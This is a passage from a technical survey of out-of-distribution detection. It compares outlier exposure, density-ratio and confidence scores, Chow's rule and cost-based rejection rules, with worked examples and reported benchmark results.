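If s2 puts a above b and s3 does not, then g(a) must be greater than g(b). The same formula implies that if s2 ties two inputs and s3 separates them, s3 puts the one with the lower g first. So whenever the two scores disagree, s3 is further from the order given by the density ratio, and its AUROC cannot be higher than that of s2. The argument does not cover other test outliers. For example, if a test had all its inliers at D and all its outliers at B, s3 would separate them perfectly and s2 would get every pair wrong.

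### How the outlier weight changes the ranking

Changing λ leaves the ranking by s1 unchanged, but it does affect s2 and s3, which combine g with the class confidence. The density ratios of the four inputs are 9 for A and B, 3/7 for C and 1 for D. Keeping these ratios and the class confidences fixed gives the following orders:

| λ | Order by s1 | Order by s2 | Order by s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A = B, D, C | C, A, D, B | C, A, D, B |
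| 0.1 | A = B, D, C | A, C, D, B | A, C, D, B |
| 1 | A = B, D, C | A, C, B, D | A, C, D, B |
| 10 | A = B, D, C | A, B, D, C | A, B, C, D |
| 100 | A = B, D, C | A, B, D, C | A, B, D, C |

For example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises g from 0.5 to 0.91 for D, but only from 0.9 to 0.99 for B. The product score therefore rises to 0.455 for D and 0.297 for B, so D overtakes B.

As λ approaches zero, g approaches 1 for every input with a positive density ratio and stays at 0 for inputs that are impossible under p_in. Where g approaches 1, both scores approach m, the confidence of a classifier trained without outliers. This is why C, the probable outlier, ranks first when λ = 0.01.

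When λ is very large, g is approximately r/λ. The product score then ranks inputs by r · m, and the uniform-label score ranks them by r · (m − 1/K). So neither score ranks by r alone, even with an extreme outlier weight. Such a large weight also brings the values of s3 closer together. At λ = 100, all four lie between 0.103 and 0.171, and the values for C and D differ by less than 0.0002, a gap that a real network would struggle to learn.

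With outlier exposure, λ is therefore part of the definition of the score. If a model instead estimates g and the class probabilities separately, the engineer can compute the density ratio r = λ · g/(1 − g) and use it to compute s2 or s3 for any other λ without retraining. Doing this with an outlier-exposure model requires recovering g from the K class probabilities, which is not always possible.

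### Euro coins and poker chips

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which the information about g disappears completely. A classifier sees a photograph of one side of a one-euro coin and has to name the country that issued it. One side of the coin is the same in every country, and the other has a national design. The training set has the same number of photographs from each of the K countries, half showing the common side and half showing the national side. The training outliers are poker chips, which are easy to tell from coins.

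A photograph of the common side contains no information about the country, so its class confidence is 1/K. Its uniform-label score is then also 1/K, even though the photograph certainly shows a coin. A poker chip has g = 0 and gets the same score. (The appendix of the paper misprints the chip case, giving 1 for both the discriminator's output and s3. The correct values are 0 and 1/K.) With 20 countries, the scores are:

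| Photograph | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both s1 and s2 separate coins from chips perfectly. With s3, half of the inliers tie with every outlier, so AUROC is 0.75. To accept 95% of coins, a detector using s3 must accept photographs of the common side and therefore all the chips, so FPR95 is 100%.

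The product score separates the common side from the chips by only 0.05, so it needs an accurate discriminator. If the discriminator gives a chip g = 0.1 and the classifier confidently assigns the chip to one country, s2 is about 0.1, higher than for the common side of a real coin. The posterior score still separates the two easily.

The problem also arises before training reaches the optimum. Suppose the same photographs of the common side appear under every country's label. The K labels for each photograph then average to a uniform target, which is also the target for a chip. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the full training set therefore treats the common side and the chips alike from the start.

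The tie is exact only because the classes are equally common. If 30% of the coins came from one country, the best guess for a common side would be right 30% of the time, so its s3 would be 0.3, well above the chip's 0.05. But many classification tasks have some inliers that are nearly as uninformative, such as a blurred photograph of a leaf, and s3 brings the scores of all of them closer to those of outliers.

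### Recovering the inlier posterior

If at least one class is impossible for x, the outputs of an ideal outlier-exposure model do reveal g. No class can receive less than (1 − g)/K, the amount that comes from outliers, so the smallest output satisfies

min f_k(x) ≥ (1 − g(x))/K.

Rearranging gives a lower bound on the inlier posterior:

g(x) ≥ 1 − K · min f_k(x).

The right-hand side equals g(x) · (1 − K · min p(k|x, in)), so the bound is exact when some class has probability zero. In the cat example, the smallest output is 0.02 and the bound is 1 − 10 · 0.02 = 0.8, the true value of g. We can then also recover each class probability by subtracting 0.02 from its output and dividing by 0.8, which for cat gives (0.62 − 0.02)/0.8 = 0.75.

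For the common side of a coin, no country is impossible and all outputs are 1/K, so the bound is zero even though g is 1. The same outputs would be optimal for any g from 0 (an outlier) to 1. The class probabilities sum to one, so only K − 1 of them are independent, and adding g gives K unknowns. An outlier-exposure model's outputs contain only K − 1 independent numbers, so recovering g requires an extra assumption, such as an impossible class.

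Conversion in the other direction always works. A model with an extra class can compute s3 by adding 1/K of its outlier probability to its largest known-class probability. For the cat, s3 is 0.6 + 0.2/10 = 0.62.

The bound is also sensitive to a trained network's errors, because it multiplies any error in the smallest output by K. With 100 classes, an input with g = 0.9 and at least one impossible class has a smallest output of 0.001. If the network outputs 0.002 instead, the estimated bound falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Errors also tend to make the smallest of many outputs too small, so the estimated bound can exceed the true g.

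### Entropy and energy of an outlier-exposure model

The largest probability is not the only score that an engineer can compute from the K outputs. The entropy, −Σ f_k log f_k, is lower for more concentrated predictions, so its negative can serve as a score. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction,

−(1/K) · (log f_1(x) + … + log f_K(x)),

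which is zero for no prediction and smallest, at log K, for a uniform one. Higher values therefore indicate inliers. This score worked better than the largest probability on their outlier-exposure models, and they point out that it takes account of classes with little probability.

With two classes, all these scores are ranking-equivalent, since the largest probability determines the other one. With more classes, they can rank inputs differently. Consider two versions of input B, both with g = 0.9 and m = 0.3. In the first, only four of the ten classes are possible, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. In the second, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.7 equally. For D, assume two classes have probability 0.5 each.

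| Input | g | s3 | Entropy | Uniform cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, four possible classes | 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| B, ten possible classes | 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| D, two possible classes | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.92 | 2.64 |

Both entropy-based scores put the first version of B above D, as s1 does, because the six impossible classes have outputs of only 0.01. They wrongly put the second version below D, as s3 does. So they can capture some information about g that the largest probability misses, but they still mix novelty with uncertainty about the class. They also fail on the coins, because the ideal model gives the same K probabilities for the common side and for a chip, and no function of these probabilities can separate the two.

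Energy is different because it depends on the logits, not just the probabilities. As with an ordinary classifier, the optimum doesn't determine the energy, so an ideal outlier-exposure model could give chips a higher energy than coins, a lower one, or the same.

In a real network, training does affect the energy. If the logits can move freely, a small gradient step on an outlier changes its energy by an amount proportional to

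(f_1² + … + f_K²) − 1/K.

This is positive unless the prediction is already uniform, so each step on an outlier raises its energy. Energy is a usable score for networks trained with outlier exposure. In *AOE*'s tests of an ordinary outlier-exposure model on CIFAR-100, it gave an FPR95 of 50.6% on far outliers, compared with 54.8% for the largest probability and 51.1% for GEN, a generalised form of entropy. On near outliers, all three were between 30.2% and 30.7%.

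### Other labels for outliers

Nothing in the derivation requires the outlier target to be uniform. If the target for class k is q(k|x), the average target gives

f_k(x) = g(x) · p(k|x, in) + (1 − g(x)) · q(k|x).

The largest output is the expected accuracy if outliers have labels drawn from q. For an input that is certainly an outlier, it equals the largest q(k|x), which is at least 1/K. Uniform labels reach this minimum, so they give such inputs the lowest possible score. If q(k|x) instead equals p(k|x, in), the output is p(k|x, in) for any g, and training on outliers does not change the optimum.

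Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the overall class frequencies as the target for outliers when some classes are much more common than others, although uniform labels worked well enough on their datasets. With this target, the optimal classifier can rank inputs in the wrong order if the score is still the largest probability. Suppose that two classes make up 90% and 10% of inliers. An input that is certainly an outlier then scores 0.9. An input with g = 0.8 that would certainly belong to the rare class if it were an inlier scores only 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.82. With uniform labels, the outlier would score 0.5 and the other input 0.9, which is the right order.

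Class frequencies can also change the predicted class. If g falls to 0.4 for the same input, the outputs are 0.54 for the common class and 0.46 for the rare one, so the classifier predicts the common class, which the input cannot belong to. Class frequencies also bring back the tie between coins and chips when some countries are more common than others, because the coins' common side and the chips both receive the overall frequencies as their target.

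A better score in this case compares each output with its outlier target. Since f_k(x) is at least (1 − g(x)) · q(k|x), the earlier bound becomes

g(x) ≥ 1 − min [f_k(x)/q(k|x)],

where the minimum runs over classes with a positive target. For the rare-class input with g = 0.8, the common class has an output of 0.18 and a target of 0.9. The bound is 1 − 0.18/0.9 = 0.8, which is exact. For a certain outlier it is zero.

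*AOE* lets the target depend on the input. It argues that uniform labels discard useful relations between outliers and known classes, such as the resemblance between a school bus and a truck, and calls this over-softening. Its target for an outlier is the network's own prediction after dividing the logits by a temperature T, so the target for class k is proportional to f_k^(1/T). For example, when T = 2, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) gives the target (0.75, 0.25). When T = 1, the target equals the prediction, so the outlier has no effect. As T grows, the target approaches uniform.

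The method learns T during training and keeps it between 1 and 10. One version alternates between two steps. It first adjusts T to bring the softened predictions closer to uniform, then holds the targets fixed while training the network to match them. The other version updates T and the network together.

Because the target moves with the prediction, the optimum has to be consistent with itself:

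f_k(x) = g(x) · p(k|x, in) + (1 − g(x)) · q_T(k|x), with q_T(k|x) proportional to f_k(x)^(1/T).

If an input is certain to be an outlier, g is zero and the prediction must equal its own softened version. When T is greater than 1 and every class has positive probability, only the uniform prediction meets this condition. Starting from (0.9, 0.1) with T = 2, the first target is (0.75, 0.25). Once the network matches it, the next is (0.63, 0.37), and the sequence converges to (0.5, 0.5). In the joint version, both outlier terms also reach their minimum of zero only at a uniform prediction. So for inputs that are certain to be outliers, *AOE* has the same optimum as ordinary outlier exposure but approaches it more gradually. The prediction can still reflect an outlier's resemblance to a truck if training stops before the prediction becomes uniform, or if T falls so close to 1 that the outliers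 have almost no effect.

The optima differ for inputs that could be either inliers or outliers. Suppose there are two classes, and an input has g = 0.5 and would certainly belong to the first class if it were an inlier. Uniform labels give a largest output of 0.75. With targets held fixed in each step and T = 2, the self-consistent value is 0.854. The softened target gives more weight to the likely class, so the output stays closer to the class confidence of 1. The score therefore depends less on g than s3 does for this input. The coin example is unaffected because the common side and the chips both still receive uniform predictions.

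The paper supports its method with an upper bound on the difference between the mean scores of inliers and outliers. The bound is weak evidence about detection, because rescaling a score changes the difference in means but not the AUROC. It also contains a remainder term of unspecified size.

The experiments are more favourable. The joint version lowered FPR95 on far outliers from 54.8% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 13.1% to 10.6% on CIFAR-10. Fixing T at 4.5 gave a similar average on CIFAR-100, 46.3%, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the learned temperature.

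The CIFAR-100 result used ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network. With the WideResNet network, ordinary outlier exposure already reached 36.3%, and *AOE* lowered this only to 35.0%. The optimum for a given target does not depend on the network, so most of the larger gain probably comes from how the softer targets affect the training of ResNet-18. According to the paper, its targets also become nearly uniform for outliers that resemble none of the known classes, so the two methods differ little in that case.

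## Doubt about the class and novelty of the input

A blurred photograph of an apple leaf can be worth rejecting because the classifier would probably get it wrong, even though it is an inlier. A photograph of a car can be worth rejecting because it is not an inlier. The best score for detecting likely mistakes on inliers is the class confidence m(x), and the best score for detecting novelty is the density ratio r(x). Depending on where the outliers fall, the two scores can rank inputs identically or in almost opposite orders.

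### Chow's rule

Selective classification deals only with likely mistakes on inliers. Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting an input costs d. Predicting class k is wrong with probability 1 − p(k|x, in), so the cheapest prediction is the most probable class, with an expected cost of 1 − m(x). Rejecting is cheaper when

1 − m(x) > d.

This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. With d = 0.1, it rejects every input whose most probable class has less than a 90% chance of being right. Since m is at least 1/K, the rule rejects nothing if d is 1 − 1/K or more.

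It can be hard to weigh rejections against mistakes, for example when a mistake harms a patient and a rejection takes up a doctor's time. An engineer can instead set a target for coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier accepts, or for selective risk, its average loss on the accepted inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best rule keeps the same form whether the aim is the lowest selective risk at a required coverage or the highest coverage at a permitted selective risk. The rule accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and chooses at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the expected loss at x is 1 − m(x).

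The novelty rule rejects x when r(x) falls below a threshold. The joint distribution of inliers and their labels is p_in(x) · p(k|x, in). Class confidence depends only on p(k|x, in), while the density ratio depends only on p_in(x) and p_out(x), so either score can change while the other stays the same. Relabeling the leaf photographs by the day of the week they were taken lowers m to about 1/7 for every photograph but doesn't change r. Using flowers instead of cars as the outliers changes r but not m.

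### Two classes and two kinds of outlier

Let the inliers come equally often from two classes, N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1). The class confidence is

m(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)),

which is ½ midway between the classes and rises towards 1 on both sides. With d = 0.1, Chow's rule rejects |x| < 0.55. This removes 6.8% of inliers and lowers the error rate on the rest from 2.3% to 0.6%.

If the outliers follow N(0, 1), most of them fall between the classes. The density ratio is then r(x) = e^(−2) · cosh(2x), which rises with |x|, as confidence does. The two scores therefore rank inputs in the same order, and both have an AUROC of 0.855. In this case, an optimal classifier trained without outliers would be the best possible detector.

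If the outliers instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the ratio is

r(x) = 5e^(−2) · cosh(2x) · exp(−0.48x²).

It rises until |x| is about 2.1 and then falls towards zero, while confidence keeps rising.

| x | m(x) | r(x), outliers with sd 1 | r(x), outliers with sd 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.51 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 202 | 0.47 |
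| 8 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ | 600,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At x = 8, an input is about seven million times as probable under the broad outlier distribution as under p_in, yet its class is practically certain if it is an inlier. Confidence is highest for inputs far from zero, and the region |x| > 3.8 contains 45% of these outliers but only 4% of inliers. Confidence therefore has an AUROC of 0.31 and an FPR95 of 93%, compared with 0.77 and 53% for the density ratio.

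Only about one inlier in two billion exceeds 8, so a real training set would provide almost no information about m there. A network's output at x = 8 therefore depends on how it extrapolates. The log-odds between the classes are 4x, so logistic regression fits this example exactly and extrapolates to near-certainty.

### When confidence can serve as a novelty score

Confidence is an optimal novelty score exactly when r(x) = φ(m(x)) for some strictly increasing function φ, or equivalently when

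p_out(x) = p_in(x)/φ(m(x)).

With the narrow outliers in the example, φ(m) = 1/(2e² · √(m(1 − m))), which rises as m increases from ½ to 1. In general, for confidence to be an optimal score, outliers must be most common, relative to inliers, where the known classes are hardest to tell apart, and inputs with equal confidence must have equal density ratios. Detecting novelty with confidence therefore requires an assumption about p_out, just as detecting it with p_in does.

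Confidence can still be useful when this condition fails. Its AUROC exceeds 0.5 whenever a random inlier is more likely to score above a random outlier in confidence than below it. This is plausible for outliers that slightly resemble several classes, but less so for outliers that strongly show the feature separating one class from another. For example, a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks by size alone may be more certain that a house is a truck than that a small truck is one.

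### A class missing from training

Narasimhan and colleagues show that confidence can fail badly even when the outliers are another class of the same kind of data. They study the open-set problem in which training covers K classes and all test outliers come from one further class.

In the test data, the probability that x belongs to the unseen class is 1 − g(x). If rejecting an inlier costs a and accepting an outlier costs b, the optimal rule is to reject when 1 − g(x) > t, with t = a/(a + b). Narasimhan and colleagues rewrite the rule in terms of confidence. The condition is equivalent to 1/g(x) > 1/(1 − t), and multiplying both sides by g(x) · m(x) gives

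m(x) > g(x) · m(x)/(1 − t).

The optimal rule rejects x when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold that varies with x. The paper calls this the precise "opposite" of the usual baseline, which rejects x when confidence is too low.

That description is misleading, because the threshold is itself proportional to m(x). Confidence cancels from both sides, leaving g(x) < 1 − t. Four inputs from the discussion of outlier exposure show the effect, here with t = 0.4:

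| Input | g | m | Threshold for m | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.43 | Accept |
| B | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Accept |
| C | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Reject |
| D | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Reject |

The optimal rule ignores confidence. It accepts both A and B, which have the same g but very different confidences, whereas a rule that reversed confidence thresholding would have to reject A before D. The word "opposite" is accurate only when comparing inputs with the same product g · m, where higher confidence implies a lower g.

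When an unseen class is added to the two-class example, the best order for rejecting inputs depends on that class's distribution. If the unseen class follows N(0, 1), the optimal rule rejects the least confident inputs first, as the baseline does. If it follows N(8, 1), confidence has an AUROC of about 0.00001, and rejecting the most confident inputs first is almost perfect. The classifier's training data can't determine which order to use, because the known classes are the same in both cases.

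Confidence can also carry no information about whether an input belongs to the unseen class. In an example by Narasimhan and colleagues, all known classes are equally probable at every x, so m is 1/K everywhere, however probable the unseen class is. They prove that for any confidence threshold there are class probabilities for which the baseline disagrees with the optimal rule. Their proof uses one distribution for low thresholds and another for high ones, but mixing the two gives a single distribution on which every threshold fails. Suppose there are ten known classes, the unseen class has probability 0.99 for half of the inputs and 0.01 for the other half, and the known classes share the rest equally. Confidence is then 0.1 for every input, so a threshold of 0.1 or less accepts everything and a higher one rejects everything. The baseline makes the wrong decision on half of the inputs either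 way, while the density ratio has an AUROC of 0.99.

The largest logit can fail in the same way, since it also contains no information about p_out.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn such examples into a general objection to detectors built on ordinary classifiers. They argue that these detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from another distribution. Detectors based on uncertainty measure doubt about which known label to assign, and those based on features measure whether the network's internal representation of an input is far from those of the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has the features that the network uses to tell the two apart.

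An extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tests both kinds of detector, mainly on networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detectors based on uncertainty can fail because some inliers are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers were much less certain about these than about other inliers. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish these ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

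Such detectors can also fail because the classifier is confident on outliers. A small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did trucks. On ImageNet, uncertainty scores were little better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures from inliers. Across 14 networks and three sets of outliers, the largest softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, entropy and energy also averaged above 60%. With ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, the largest softmax probability had an FPR95 of 83.2% with ResNet-18 and 56.2% with a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data.

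The problem is not confined to images. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on inliers. With sentence pairs based on image captions as outliers, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for the four uncertainty scores. With pairs based on questions about Wikipedia, it was between 82.6% and 88.4%. (The main text gives this second result as above 92%, which does not match the detailed figures.)

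Feature-based detectors can fail because training a classifier encourages only features that help separate the known classes. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score, based on distance from the class means, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear "oracle" classifier on the features of both ImageNet inliers and ImageNet-OOD outliers, then tested it on new examples. They call its error, one minus its AUROC, irreducible for any feature-based method. This error exceeded 5% even for their largest network. But a linear classifier may miss differences that a nonlinear one would find, so the experiment does not establish a limit for all detectors. The true limit is the AUROC of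 the density ratio between inlier and outlier features.

The features may also contain the right information mixed with much that is irrelevant. Keeping only the principal components (directions of greatest variation) that worked best against a given set of outliers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. Choosing those components required examples of the outliers, and the choice did not transfer to other outliers. With one network, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures, plants and animals. A closer fit to the inliers did not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, the fit to inliers got worse while detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

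These results agree with the theory, in which the best way to weight features depends on p_out. Classifier scores can still be useful. Across 54 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better detection, and pretraining on more varied data also improved detection.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty, such as ensembles. This uncertainty shrinks as the number of inliers grows, but the outliers remain just as different from the inliers. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, its detection performance fell towards that of a model without epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues cite the same argument when they separate detection from estimating regret. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) also uses it to argue that out-of-distribution detection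 is the wrong test for its method, which estimates doubt caused by imprecise labels.

### The critique of outlier exposure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives three reasons why outlier exposure is not a general answer to the objection, even though training with auxiliary outliers shows the network examples of what to reject. The network still has only the K known classes as outputs, features that identify one kind of outlier may not identify another, and training for high uncertainty on many images can harm classification.

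The experiment behind this argument gave mixed results. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test sets of new classes, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the natural photographs used as training outliers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell, and accuracy on images of the same classes from other sources, or with added noise and blur, fell by more than 10%. This second drop matters if the classifier should handle such images rather than reject them.

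The theory explains part of this loss of accuracy. At its optimum, outlier exposure does not affect accuracy on inliers, so the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 must come from imperfect training. But a blurred or unusual photograph may fall in a region where training outliers are common and inliers never occur. There g is zero, and the ideal output gives every class the same probability.

The objection to having only K outputs is partly right. The uniform-label score is low for ambiguous inliers, but an in-versus-out discriminator or an extra class avoids this. Li and colleagues agree that an extra class is the most natural correction, but object that its training outliers have to resemble the test outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.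 It failed because two classes are a very narrow choice of training outliers, although its objective was right for the outliers it received.

They conclude that researchers should develop methods for estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A discriminator already estimates this probability, 1 − g(x), once someone has chosen the outliers.

A detector can also score low on a benchmark simply because the supposed outliers belong to a class in its training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector tested on scanned documents. The supposed outliers were memos, but memos were one of the training classes, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks, AUROC rose to 0.911. This does not refute the critique, because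 across 19 correctly constructed tests, a linear classifier with access to labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such access matched it.

### Users who want to reject both

Many users of a classifier want to avoid acting on wrong predictions, whether the error arises because the input is ambiguous or because it is new. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that safety monitors should be judged by how well they discard incorrect predictions rather than by how well they detect outliers. In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) similarly want a reliable model to reject both inputs from new classes and inputs from familiar classes that it misclassifies under changed conditions. They note that there may be a trade-off between rejecting the two kinds of input.

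*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data and finds that misclassified inliers with low confidence, which made up 93.2% of all misclassified inliers, overlap with outliers in score. Rejecting one of these inputs is a false alarm if the goal is to detect novelty, but correct if the goal is to avoid wrong predictions. Narasimhan and colleagues make the same point about standard detectors, which tend to reject misclassified inliers and so can look worse than they are.

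The choice of aim can also change which method looks best. In *ImageNet-OOD*, the paper that introduced the test set, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that complex detectors performed similarly to the largest softmax probability, or worse, when the task was to detect failures and the tests included familiar classes under changed conditions. Chow's rule makes this less surprising, because a well-trained classifier's largest probability approximates m(x), the best score for detecting its mistakes on inliers.

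A user who wants to reject both kinds of error has a reason to reject an ambiguous inlier, but no reason to accept a dog that the classifier confidently calls a truck. This goal therefore answers only half of the critique, and the user needs information about novelty as well as confidence. Other users need information about novelty alone. For example, a biologist searching photographs for undiscovered species would waste time on blurred pictures of common ones.

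Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, show how separate tests can rank classifiers differently. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and the detection of handwritten digits as outliers, but made confidence less useful for identifying mistakes on CIFAR-100.

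They propose accepting an input only if its novelty score and its confidence score each pass their own threshold. Their main metric is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified inliers, and recall is the share of all inliers that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The normally trained network did best on this metric. Adding a novelty score to the confidence score clearly helped when outliers were very different from the inliers, but helped only marginally when they were similar.

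Some of the improvement comes from the metric itself, which uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data. The possible pairs include one with a novelty threshold so low that it rejects nothing, so two scores can never do worse than confidence alone on this metric. They could do worse in use, where an engineer has to choose both thresholds in advance.

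## The best rule when misclassified inliers and accepted outliers both cost

To reject both likely mistakes and likely outliers, an engineer should add the expected loss from misclassifying an inlier to the expected loss from accepting an outlier, and reject the input when the total exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Separate thresholds for novelty and confidence, such as those of Li and colleagues, cannot combine the two losses. An input that is somewhat ambiguous and somewhat unfamiliar may therefore pass both thresholds and still be too risky to accept.

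Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this task selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD). It requires separating correctly classified inliers from both outliers and misclassified inliers. A score that is better at separating inliers from outliers can be worse at this task. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with iNaturalist photographs as outliers, energy separated inliers from outliers better than the largest softmax probability did. But it did so by moving misclassified inliers closer to correctly classified ones, and it was no better than the softmax probability at separating outliers from correctly classified inliers. Energy was therefore the worse score for SCOD.

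### Adding the two costs

Narasimhan and colleagues set three costs: c_in for rejecting an inlier, c_out for accepting an outlier, and 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting an inlier and misclassifying it. The costs sum to one, which only fixes the unit. Correct predictions and rejected outliers cost nothing. The aim is to minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(accept and misclassify) + c_in · P_in(reject) + c_out · P_out(accept).

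Each probability is a share of inliers or of outliers, so the costs have to reflect how common outliers are. If outliers become half as common relative to inliers, c_out should halve relative to the other two costs.

At a single input x, rejecting costs c_in · p_in(x). Accepting x and predicting its most probable class costs

(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x).

Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to reject when

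(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out/r(x) > c_in.

Where p_in(x) is zero, rejecting costs nothing, so the rule rejects.

Both earlier rules are special cases of this one. If c_out = 0, accepting outliers carries no penalty, and the rule becomes Chow's rule, which rejects when 1 − m(x) > d, with d = c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in + c_out = 1, misclassification carries no penalty, and the rule rejects when r(x) < c_out/c_in. With c_in = 0.2, for example, the first rule rejects inputs whose class confidence is below 0.75, and the second rejects inputs whose density ratio is below 4.

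When all three costs are positive, dividing by 1 − c_in − c_out simplifies the rule to

(1 − m(x)) + c/r(x) > t.

Here c is the cost of accepting an outlier and t the cost of rejecting an inlier, both in units of one misclassified inlier.

Each input can be plotted with its class risk, 1 − m(x), on the horizontal axis and its outlier-to-inlier ratio, 1/r(x), on the vertical axis. The optimal rule accepts the inputs below a sloping line. Chow's rule accepts those to the left of a vertical line, the ratio rule accepts those below a horizontal line, and two separate thresholds accept those inside a rectangle. With c = 1 and t = 0.5, the optimal rule rejects an input whose class risk and ratio are both 0.4, because their sum of 0.8 exceeds t. Two separate thresholds of 0.5 would accept it.

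The value of c can change the ranking completely. The inputs A to D from the discussion of outlier exposure have class confidences of 0.95, 0.30, 0.99 and 0.50, and density ratios of 9, 9, 3/7 and 1. Their totals, (1 − m) + c/r, are:

| c | A | B | C | D | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 2.34 | 1.50 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 | A, C, B, D |
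| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.60 | A, C, D, B |

The probable outlier C ranks last when c = 1 but second when c = 0.1, because accepting an outlier then carries only a small penalty and C's class is almost certain if it is an inlier. The product score s2 with λ = 1 gives the same order as c = 0.25, and the uniform-label score s3 gives the same order as c = 0.1.

### Limits instead of costs

An engineer may find it easier to set a limit than a cost. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to accept at least a share T of the inliers. Among the systems that do so, the best one minimises

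(1 − α) · (error rate on accepted inliers) + α · (share of outliers accepted),

where α sets the relative importance of outliers. The optimal system accepts an input when

(1 − m(x)) + [α · T/(1 − α)] · 1/r(x)

is below a threshold, so it again draws a line, with c = α · T/(1 − α). The factor T appears because the error rate divides the number of mistakes by the number of accepted inliers. For α = 0.5 and T = 0.9, c is 0.9. (The paper uses r(x) for the class risk, which is 1 − m(x) here, g(x) for the ratio 1/r(x), and λ for the threshold.)

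If many inputs lie exactly on the line, the best system may have to accept some of them at random. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible inputs and, as before, make up 22.5%, 22.5%, 30% and 25% of inliers. Let α = 0.2 and T = 0.6, so that c = 0.15 and the order is A, C, D, B. Accepting A and C covers only 52.5% of inliers, but adding D raises this to 77.5%. The best system always accepts A and C and accepts D 30% of the time, which covers exactly 60%. Its objective is 0.229, compared with 0.333 for the best system that meets the limit without randomising. With continuous inputs, the line usually has zero probability, so randomising is unnecessary.

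This version of the problem does not depend on how common outliers are in deployment, which is usually unknown and can change. Narasimhan and colleagues instead limit the share of all inputs that the system rejects. Such a limit makes sense when a person with limited time must examine every rejected input, but it makes the best line depend on how common outliers are.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, minimise the error rate on accepted inliers while either capping the share of outliers accepted or requiring a minimum share of accepted inputs to be inliers. The best score is still the class risk plus c/r, but c no longer has a simple formula.

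They illustrate this with inliers from three one-dimensional normal classes, centred at −1, 1 and 3, and outliers tightly clustered around 3. The outliers therefore sit in the middle of the third class, where an inlier's class is fairly clear. The system has to accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers:

| Score | Error rate on accepted inliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 15.7% | 0.88 |
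| Class risk + 0.2/r | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Class risk | Cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
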